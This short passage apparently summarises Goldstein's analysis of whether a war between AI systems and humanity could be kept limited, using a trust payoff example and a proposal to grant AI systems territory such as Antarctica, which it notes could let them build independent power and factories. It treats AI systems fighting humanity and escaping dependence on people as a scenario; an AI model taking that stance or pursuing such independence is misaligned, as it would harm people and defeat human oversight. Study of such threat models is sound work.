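A war between AI and humanity might be harder to limit than the wars in the bombing record. American pilots spared Chinese airfields, and Russia has spared Polish refineries, because their governments feared a wider war. An AI already fighting every country would not have that reason for restraint. Enemies have also spared each other's cities partly because both had cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, towns or territory that people could spare in return.

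Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a problem of trust. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war therefore makes sense only for a side that sees at least an even chance of its enemy doing the same. Without customs or past wars to go on, both sides may lack grounds for that belief.

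One of his remedies is to give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. They would then have something to lose, and both sides would have a border to respect. But the territory would also be a sanctuary where AI systems could build their own power stations and factories, which could end the dependence on people that now makes war damaging to them.
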